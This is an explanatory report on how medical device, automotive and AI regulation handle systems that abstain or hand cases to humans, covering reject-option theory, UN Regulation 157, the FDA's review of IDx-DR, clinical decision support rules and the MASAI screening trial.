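# How regulators treat AI abstention and hand-off to humans in medicine, transport and general-purpose AI

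## What abstention and hand-off mean, and how they are measured

Designers build abstention and hand-off into automated systems for cases the systems can't handle safely. A program that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease may abstain by returning no result for a blurred image. A car that steers itself along a motorway may hand off by asking the driver to take the wheel before roadworks. Engineers have studied such behaviour since at least 1970, under names including the reject option, selective classification and learning to defer. Regulators deal with it sector by sector, and US medical device rules, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) and the rules for cars and aircraft each use their own terms for it. The same problem arises with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, but these have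 no fixed task or known user.

### The terms

A system *abstains* when it gives no answer for a case, as the retinal program does when it labels an image ungradable. It *defers* when it passes the case or decision to a person, as when X-ray software sends a doubtful film to a radiologist with no finding attached. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the technical work, treats the two together because the model rejects the case either way, and a rejected case can go to a human expert. The difference is larger in a clinic, where an abstention may leave the patient with no reading unless somebody notices.

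A *hand-off* is the full transfer of a task from system to person, including the trigger, the signal and the takeover. In a car, it might start with snow covering the lane markings, continue with a chime and a message, and end with the driver steering. The *receiver* is the person meant to take over, such as the pilot at the controls when an autopilot disconnects. For cars, the formal request is a *transition demand*, which *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines as a procedure for transferring the driving task from the system to the human driver. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its own speed and steering for long periods.

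*Fallback* here means what the system does if no person takes over, such as bringing the car to a stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which defines the "levels" of driving automation, also uses the term for the driver's own response, such as steering around a crash scene after the car signals them to take over. This report uses the narrower meaning because a regulator has to check separately whether a person can take over in time and whether the vehicle is safe if no one does.

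The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions under which a system's maker intends it to work, such as road type, speed and weather. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle restricted to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain are not always sharp. In another SAE example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines continues through a short stretch of faded lines by using map data and following the car ahead. It prompts a human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

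A system can err by continuing when it should have abstained or deferred (a *missed hand-off*) or by giving up a case it would have handled correctly (a *needless hand-off*).

### Hand-off and override

People often use "human oversight" for both hand-off, where the system has to detect its own limit and call for a person, and override, where a person has to detect the problem and step in. Regulation No. 157 defines "system override" separately from the transition demand. An override occurs when the driver's input to a control takes priority over the system while the system is still active.

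Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish such roles by asking what would happen without the person. The person is a gate if no output can take effect until they contribute, as when a computer acts only after a human approves. The person is a switch if the system produces outputs by default and the person can only stop or change those outputs, as when a computer acts unless a human vetoes it within a set time. An older, influential scale of automation places these two designs one step apart, although the person's causal role differs in kind. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, as requiring a switch that works, meaning someone who is prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to do so.

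In deferral, an AI system leaves an individual case undecided until a person decides it. This works for an X-ray, which can wait for a radiologist to read it. A car at motorway speed can't wait for its driver in the same way. After it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, it keeps driving for a while and needs a fallback if the driver doesn't respond.

Override and hand-off also require different things of the person. Override depends on monitoring, while a hand-off needs only receptivity, which is easier to keep up over a long drive or shift. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can become aware of without having been watching it. Each arrangement fails in some cases where the other might work. Baum and Laux point out that no one can override automatic emergency braking in the moment because it happens too fast. A hand-off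 never begins if the system does not detect that it cannot handle the situation. A manufacturer that fits an off switch has therefore not shown whether the system would ever hand off to a person.

### Five questions about any hand-off

A rule that merely calls for human involvement leaves nearly everything about a hand-off open. Five questions fill in the rest:

1. What triggers the hand-off?
2. How does the system signal it?
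3. Who receives it?
4. What happens if nobody responds?
5. What evidence shows that it works?

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two triggers for abstention, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has, perhaps because two diseases look alike on the scan. More training data may not help, since the missing fact may not be in the image. A case is novel when it is too unlike the training data, whether because of a broken sensor, a rare condition or a gradual change in the population. The distinction matters for design because an ordinary classifier estimates how likely each label is for a given input, not whether the input resembles anything in the training set. It can therefore be highly confident about a case it should not answer. Catching novelty usually takes a separate check on the input, which is poorly suited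 to catching ambiguity because it does not use the model's prediction.

Car rules instead classify triggers by whether they can be foreseen. Under Regulation No. 157, a planned event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route, while unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The driver has very different amounts of time to take over in the two cases.

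The driver may be doing something else when the car issues a transition demand, a request to take over, so the same regulation requires the car to immediately suspend any film or game on its built-in displays. If nobody responds, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", a procedure for reducing danger in traffic. A medical case that gets no response waits in a queue, and any harm comes from the delay.

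Evidence is the easiest question to overlook when writing rules. A test provides evidence about a trigger only if the test cases include situations that should set it off. If a maker tests its system's rejection of novel images on a data set that contains none, it learns nothing about that function, even if the headline figures are good.

### Law, guidance and standards

How binding the answers are depends on the kind of document that contains them. Binding law creates duties, and an authority can refuse or withdraw an approval when a company fails to meet them. Regulation No. 157 works this way in the countries that apply it, where carmakers obtain type approval, the official certification of a design before sale, against its text. According to the UN treaty record, it entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). A new regulation in this family takes effect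 if the parties do not object. On 28 July 2026 the UN Secretary-General received a draft, provisionally numbered 185, on automated driving systems in general. The parties have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so as of December 2026 it has not taken effect.

Regulatory guidance explains how an authority interprets the law and what it expects in an application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes much of its AI policy as guidance. A company may depart from the guidance if it still satisfies the statute.

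Technical standards come from standards bodies and professional societies. SAE International calls the use of J3016 "entirely voluntary", and the document defines terms but sets no performance requirements. Lawmakers can give a standard some force by building on it. For example, UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, as published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, refers to the SAE levels when it explains which systems may let the driver disengage from the driving task. Harmonised standards have more force in the EU. Once the Official Journal cites one, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

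SAE's Level 3 definition and Regulation No. 157 differ on the fourth question. A Level 3 car does all the driving but relies on a person who is ready to take over. It still counts as Level 3 if it can reach a safe stop when there is an empty hard shoulder but not when there is none. Regulation No. 157 doesn't allow lane keeping systems this exception, because a car whose driver fails to respond "shall perform a minimum risk manoeuvre".

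### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

Two ratios describe how a system that can abstain or defer performs on the cases it keeps. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) is a standard reference for them, though the ideas are older.

Coverage = cases the system answers ÷ all cases

Selective risk = errors on the cases it answers ÷ cases it answers

When some errors are worse than others, each error is weighted by its severity and the weights are added up. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, meaning an error on a case that the system accepted without warning. For a patient who receives an automated result, this is the risk that the result is wrong.

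Neither ratio means much alone. A system can push its selective risk close to zero by answering only the easiest few cases. A regulator could fix either ratio and let the maker optimise the other, or could set a penalty for each deferral. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy. The system estimates the expected loss on each case, answers when it is below a threshold that depends on the approach, and rejects when it is above.

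The version with a price is the oldest. C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked it out in a paper of 1970. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing and a deferral cost *d*. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Deferring costs *d* whatever happens. Answering is therefore the better choice, or at least no worse, when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, which gives Chow's rule:

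Answer only if *p* ≥ 1 − *d*

With *d* = 0.2, the system answers when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With two possible answers and *d* above 0.5, it never defers, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Setting *d* is the hard part in practice because, as Franc and colleagues observe, the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection may come in different units. For example, it is not obvious how to weigh a missed tumour against ten minutes of a radiologist's time.

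The rule also assumes that *p* is the true probability. In a calibrated model, 90% of the answers assigned a probability of 90% are correct. Suppose that *d* is 0.1 and the model assigns 95% to a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them. Under the rule, the model answers them all, with an expected loss of 0.2 each, twice the loss from deferring. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks.

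The requirement is a little weaker than it looks, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With *d* = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to avoid estimating the probabilities at all. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines common recalibration methods that stretch or compress a model's scores. These methods rarely change which cases rank as riskiest, so at a given coverage the model defers almost the same cases as before. Improving the ranking requires richer information about each case, or several models whose disagreement serves as a warning. Changes in the data after deployment cause a further loss of performance.

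### When deferral makes things worse

Coverage and selective risk don't measure what happens after a person takes over. Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. Its designers add a threshold, so that it defers 200 cases and makes 24 errors on the other 800. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk is 24 ÷ 800, or 3%, compared with the original error rate of 8% on all cases. Whether deferral improves outcomes depends on how well people handle the 200 deferred cases.

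| Human error rate on deferred cases | Human errors | Model errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| 28% | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| 30% | 60 | 24 | 84 |

If people get 15% of the deferred cases wrong, deferral removes about a third of the errors. If they get 30% wrong, the total is 84, which is worse than with no deferral. The break-even rate is the model's own error rate on the deferred cases, 56 ÷ 200 = 28%, and people have to do better than that for deferral to reduce errors. If the 200 cases had been chosen at random, they would have contained about 16 of the model's errors, and the break-even rate would have been 8%. So the better a model is at identifying the cases it would get wrong, the higher the human error rate can be before deferral adds errors.

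The example model is fairly good at choosing which cases to defer, but far from perfect. It missed 24 hand-offs and made 144 needless ones, since it would have got 144 of the 200 deferred cases right. With perfect ordering it could have deferred its 80 errors and nothing else. In the terms of Rabanser and Papernot, its accuracy at 80% coverage is 97% where the ideal is 100%, a gap of three percentage points. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a summary score that counts a success whenever the model answers correctly or rejects a case it would have got wrong. The example scores 832 out of 1,000 on that measure, against 920 for the same model with no deferral, because the measure treats a needless hand-off as just as bad as an error. That may be about right for a car on a fast road, but it is much too harsh for a radiologist with time to spare.

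The human error rate also affects the threshold in Chow's rule. If people err on 15% of deferred cases and their time is free, *d* is 0.15 and the model should answer when its confidence is at least 85%. If they err on 30%, the threshold falls to 70% and the model should answer more cases. The calculation should use people's error rate on the deferred cases, which are often the hard ones, so a radiologist's average error rate over all films may be too low. For this reason, research on learning to defer includes the expert's performance in the model's decision to answer or defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this research through work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

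Most of that work assumes that the expert's accuracy stays fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models a person who improves at first with practice and then declines with fatigue, so each deferral affects how well the person handles the next one. On this account, if a designer lowers coverage to make the model look safer, the extra work alone may push the human error rate past break-even.

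## Medical devices that return no result

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. No doctor has to read the images. If the images are too poor to judge, the program returns no result. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. It is a good first example because the abstention is simple and the FDA's reasoning is public.

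The FDA regulates only some health software as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, and some programs that merely support a clinician's decision fall outside its device rules. A regulated device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. For most moderate-risk devices that need review, the maker files a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, its "predicate". If a device is not high-risk but is too new to have a predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request instead. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, usually with its own rules, called special controls. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. IDx-DR took the De Novo route. According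 to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the FDA's decision to grant that request let later devices of the same type use the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as their predicate.

### From photograph to referral

The test takes place in a primary care clinic. A staff member, who need not have photographed an eye before, takes two pictures of each retina and sends them to the maker's server. An algorithm there checks only whether the pictures are usable. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes this algorithm as a set of separate detectors for the visible area of retina, focus, colour balance and exposure. If the pictures fail, the staff member learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and can try again.

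In the trial, the operator had three attempts to take pictures of sufficient quality. If all three failed, the patient received eye drops to widen the pupils and waited up to 30 minutes, and the operator then had up to three more attempts. If the pictures passed, a diagnostic algorithm checked them for disease and reported either that it had detected "more than mild" retinopathy or that it had not. If the pictures never passed, the final output was "insufficient quality".

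The device therefore withholds a result only when the image quality is poor, never because the diagnosis is uncertain. A sharp photograph with borderline signs of disease still gets a yes or a no, because the diagnostic algorithm applies a fixed threshold. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, includes a small study in which operators put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each. One patient got nine negative results and one positive. A device that abstained on ambiguous cases might have withheld a result for that patient. Another patient's pictures failed the quality check in five of the ten runs, and the reported 99.6% agreement excludes those runs.

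According to the device label, a patient with no result should be "immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider". The label also carries a warning that patients whose pictures fail even after the drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. When the software abstains, the clinic therefore has to arrange any deferral.

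The case passes from the camera operator to the primary care clinician and then to the eye specialist. The summary describes no fallback if nobody makes the appointment or the patient doesn't go, so the patient could still end up without a reading. This is a realistic worry, since Abràmoff and colleagues cite a figure showing that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

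### What the special controls require

The De Novo decision created a device type called "retinal diagnostic software device". Its special controls are in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available in its current form in eCFR's *Title 21*. No clause mentions patients who get no result, but two could cover them. Makers must test accuracy "across the range of available device outcomes", and the label must summarise clinical performance "for each output, with confidence intervals". If "insufficient quality" counts as an outcome or an output, which is a natural reading, makers have to report on it. The first clause requires sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). Neither measure has an obvious way to count patients who got no result, and the regulation doesn't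 specify one.

The other relevant controls address poor images as a problem with the input. Makers must train users to take good photographs, test whether the training works and warn about factors that affect image quality. They must also warn users that the device does not screen for other diseases, that patients need follow-up care and that the device provides no treatment. The instruction to retest or refer a patient after a failed test comes from IDx-DR's own label. The text of the regulation does not require later makers to repeat it, although FDA reviewers could still ask for it.

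The FDA's table of health risks in the Innolitics copy takes the same approach, listing "operator failure to provide images that meet input quality specifications" alongside false positives and false negatives. This attributes the failure to the operator, but some eyes are hard for anyone to photograph. In the trial, cataracts significantly increased the number of attempts and the need for drops.

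The regulation also sets no minimum coverage. The closest equivalent was in the company's own usability plan, which required newly trained operators to obtain four usable photographs from at least 80% of patients. A device that abstained on one patient in five could have met this requirement. Later products have kept the third output. AEYE-DS, a rival system that the FDA cleared in 2022, also reports "insufficient quality", according to its Innolitics record.

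### The pivotal trial

IDx funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and held the results, so the company could access neither. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After the IDx-DR test, a professional photographer dilated the participants' pupils, took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and scanned the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's output. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure enough participants had retinopathy.

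Of the 892 people who completed every step, 40 had no complete expert grading. The software gave a result for 819 of the other 852, a coverage of 96.1%. It detected 173 of the 198 people with disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's main figures, which are statistically adjusted, are a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference standard, which used better photographs of a larger area of the retina.

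Of the 819 people who got a result from the software, 90 got a wrong one, a selective risk of 11%. Most of these errors were false alarms, which send a healthy person to a specialist who can correct the mistake. The 25 missed cases are more serious because those patients went home with a negative result. They were 4.3% of the 581 people who tested negative. The software detected everyone at level 43 or above on the severity scale, so the missed cases were mostly at the milder end.

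The high coverage depended on retries and the drops. About 65% of participants had usable pictures at the first attempt, and another 12% did after one or two retries. The remaining 23.6% needed the drops. A clinic without drops, or without time for them to work, would have got results for only about three-quarters of these patients.

For that reason, the 96% may not hold in everyday use. The company supplied the drops, and the trial excluded people who reported blurred vision or persistent vision loss. Rates in ordinary clinics will depend on the staff, the patients and the time available, and the special controls don't require makers to publish those rates after sale. *LumineticsGo*, a later version of the system, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. It keeps essentially the same quality check, according to *Mitigation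 of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The same check may reject a different share of pictures from a different camera, so each combination of check and camera needs its own coverage figure.

Clouded or ungradable lenses were far more common among the 73 people left out of the accuracy analysis (48%) than among the 819 in it (10%), so those left out were not a random sample. The 73 include 33 people without a software result and 40 without an expert grading, so the software's quality check doesn't account for the whole difference. Ten of the 33 (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of those who got a result, but in a group this small the difference may be due to chance.

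### Counting the patients who got no result

The trial's main accuracy figures leave out those 33 people. To see how much this can matter, suppose 200 people have a disease, and a test detects 170, misses 20 and gives no result for 10.

| Treatment of the 10 people with no result | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 170 ÷ 190 | 89.5% |
| Counted as missed | 170 ÷ 200 | 85% |
| All referred, and a specialist finds the disease | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |

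Leaving out the ten people with no result gives the same sensitivity as assuming that the test would have detected about nine of them. Counting them all as missed is right if nobody follows them up. The 90% figure is right only if all ten see a specialist who diagnoses them correctly. If only five do, sensitivity is 87.5%. The combined accuracy of the software and the specialists therefore depends partly on whether people get appointments, which the software doesn't control.

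The same calculation applies to IDx-DR. Sensitivity is 87.4% with the ten diseased patients left out, 83.2% if they count as missed, and 88.0% if a specialist finds the disease in all ten. The lowest figure is below the 85% target, but the trial would still have passed, because the formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, and a rough 95% confidence interval around 83.2% runs from 78% to 88%.

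The other 23 people without a result did not have the disease. If the clinic refers them all, they count as false alarms, and specificity drops from 89.5% to 86.3%. A maker that counts referrals as positive results when calculating sensitivity should also do so when calculating specificity.

Abràmoff and colleagues report a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, which assumes that the software was wrong about the people who had no complete expert grading. This figure does not cover the people for whom the software gave no result.

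The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic studies lists discarding equivocal results when calculating accuracy as an inappropriate practice. A maker could argue that an unusable photograph is a failed sample, not an equivocal result. The agency's more recent draft on AI directly addresses this argument.

### The 2025 draft guidance

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025, covers what makers should include when they apply to market a device that uses AI. In an appendix, the FDA warns that a quality check may discard cases as "low quality" when they are only difficult. Its example is two hypothetical phone apps for detecting a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more photographs than app B. App A may then appear more accurate only because its results exclude the hard cases. It may also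 leave more patients than necessary without an answer.

To address this, the FDA recommends that makers measure the proportion of cases the quality check rejects and recalculate accuracy as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. In the example of 200 patients, the maker would report the 85% figure alongside the 89.5%. This worst-case figure is deliberately harsh and ignores any benefit from referral, but a maker cannot improve it by rejecting more patients.

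Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA asks makers to describe their quality checks and explain how they set any thresholds. If losing an input could stop the device from producing an output, the label should explain the effect on performance. The label should also disclose all known limitations, including some too minor for a formal warning. The FDA gives the example of a model trained on only a few cases of a rare form of a disease. A user would want to know this if the model suggested that diagnosis.

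The agency recommends studying, where feasible, how much a device's output varies when the same patient is tested again. It also wants the public summary of an application to describe the statistical confidence of the device's predictions. These recommendations concern what reviewers and users should know about uncertainty, and they leave the maker to decide whether a device should withhold an answer when its confidence is low.

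The draft's sample application falls short of the advice in the appendix. It describes an invented program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X" and gives one of three outputs: disease present, disease unlikely, or an error message when the recording fails a quality check. The results table divides all 25,000 patients between the first two outputs. The application gives no rate for the error message and no worst-case analysis. The study had already excluded recordings with corrupt or missing data, so it gives little indication of how often the program would abstain in a clinic. A maker that copied the sample closely would leave out the figures that the appendix recommends.

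FDA guidance is advisory even in final form, and the agency does not appear to have finalised this draft as of December 2026. The FDA has placed the final version on the "B-list", the lower-priority group of its planned guidance. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, has said the centre plans to issue it. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

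### Changing the threshold after authorisation

A maker may want to adjust the quality check once a device is in use, perhaps because clinics complain about too many failed tests. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required the company to supply a protocol stating how large a change to the algorithm would need a new 510(k). The protocol concerned changes that would alter the false positive and false negative rates. Moving the quality threshold can alter these rates because it changes which patients get a result. The company later filed a new 510(k) for an updated procedure for taking the photographs, and the FDA cleared it in June 2021. According to the Innolitics record, the application included software and usability testing but no new clinical data.

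Makers can now also use a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. The FDA reviews these changes along with the device, and the maker can then make them without a new application each time. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

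By inference, a plan could probably cover an abstention threshold if it named the threshold, limited how far the maker could move it and set out the tests that each new setting had to pass. If the authorised plan did not mention the threshold, the maker could not rely on the plan to change it and would have to consider whether the change needed a new application.

The choice of tests would matter a great deal. Suppose the maker in the earlier example tightens its quality check. Of the 200 people with disease, the test now detects 160, misses 10 and gives no result for 30. Sensitivity among those who get a result rises from 89.5% to 94.1%, although the test finds ten fewer people with the disease. A plan that only required this figure not to fall would allow the change. Counting people without a result as missed, as in the FDA's worst-case analysis, would show sensitivity falling from 85%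 to 80%.

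## Medical software that leaves the decision to a clinician

IDx-DR gives a result without a doctor having to read the photographs, so the FDA wanted evidence that the software was accurate by itself. Much other medical software gives a doctor or nurse a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Under US law, such software can fall outside device regulation. The developer then needs no FDA authorisation, and nobody has to check before sale whether clinicians weigh the recommendations or just accept them.

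### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. It concerns "clinical decision support", a loose label for programs such as drug-interaction warnings and lists of treatment options. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads the statute. A software function escapes the definition of a device only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

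1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

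Most of what people think of as medical AI does not qualify for the exemption because of the rule on images and signals (criterion 1). A program that analyses a mammogram is a device no matter how much it leaves to the radiologist, while a program that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

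Under the rule on recommendations (criterion 3), software may offer options but not directives, so a ranked list of treatments qualifies but a specific diagnosis does not. In 2026 the FDA softened this rule by saying it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

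Criterion 4, independent review, is the one that concerns the clinician. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. This is the closest the guidance comes to abstention, but it recommends only disclosure, so a program can note that a kidney test is missing and still recommend a dose.

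In two of the FDA's examples, the clinician makes the final choice, but the programs are classified differently because of the information they supply. A program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease is exempt if it identifies the practice guidelines behind the list and shows how the patient's details match them. A program that ranks treatments for depression from a database of clinical studies is a device, because it gives the clinician neither the full study reports nor the studies closest to the patient's case.

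In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is a gate, because nothing happens to the patient until the clinician acts. Every case goes to a person, so there is no trigger to design and no fallback to test. Safety then depends entirely on the clinician. Yet the statutory test is what the developer intends the software to enable, which a developer can largely show through the design and labelling. The FDA says that "in some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing", but it sets no pass mark, and a developer who concludes that its product is exempt does not have to submit the results. The statute does allow the government, after notice and comment, to bring a type of software back under device rules if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

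### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

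Under the 2022 text, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the rule on recommendations. Faruq and Deoras, two FDA officials, explain in their 2026 presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA now considers urgency under the rule on independent review. The result is often the same, because the FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new leniency. A program that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours is a device, as is one that searches a patient's records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm.

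The FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says in the guidance that the bias grows when people have to act urgently, citing only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the revision as incremental. The EU's AI Act also addresses automation bias, but as part of a duty of human oversight.

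Urgency plausibly makes clinicians less likely to review a recommendation. The exemption depends on the stronger assumption that a clinician who has time and the right information will usually review it. The experiments described below give reasons to doubt that assumption.

### Triage software that only reorders the queue

The FDA has one type of image-analysis device that leaves the human reading fully in place. In February 2018 it authorised ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) turned that decision into a general rule, section 892.2080 of Title 21. A triage device notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent image is waiting. It must not mark a location on the image, it "does not remove cases from a reading queue",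 and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases".

If the software crashes or misses a stroke, the scan stays in the queue and a radiologist will still read it. But a wrong alert can delay other patients. If each scan takes five minutes to read and the software wrongly flags three scans from further down the list, every patient those three overtake waits 15 minutes longer, including any stroke patient the software failed to flag. The FDA lists this delay among the risks of the device type, along with the danger that clinicians will treat a triage alert as a diagnosis.

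According to the text of the rule on FindLaw, makers must show that the device provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time before a clinician reviews the prioritised images. They must also report the accuracy of the underlying algorithm and describe on the label situations in which the device may fail. The rule does not require them to measure how much longer unflagged patients wait.

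In April 2026 the FDA denied a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt triage software and three other types of radiology software from premarket review. The petition drew more than 45 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Harrison.ai argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily notice if a change to the software made it less safe or effective. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency answered that the truth about a patient may not emerge until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an alarm is true or false.

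That answer fits poorly with the decision-support exemption, which relies on a professional to catch bad advice. The two cases do differ, since a doctor can compare a drug recommendation with a published guideline but has no such document for a faint shadow on an X-ray. But a prediction from a statistical model trained on thousands of patient records may be just as hard to check, even if it uses no images.

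### MASAI: one reader or two

Software can also determine how much human attention a case gets. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but there are too few radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in south-west Sweden, tested whether software could identify which examinations need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

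*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The worklist also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the program could mark suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.

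3,800 examinations, or 7.2%, scored 10 and went to two readers. The software failed to process another 342, which received ordinary double reading. This fallback is well designed because a software failure returns the examination to the existing level of care.

| Result | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
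| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. The trial's main outcome, in the last row of the table, is the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, so they include cancers that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore rules out a rise of 20%, the limit that the researchers set in advance, but it does not establish a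 fall. The headline "12% reduction" in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) could be chance.

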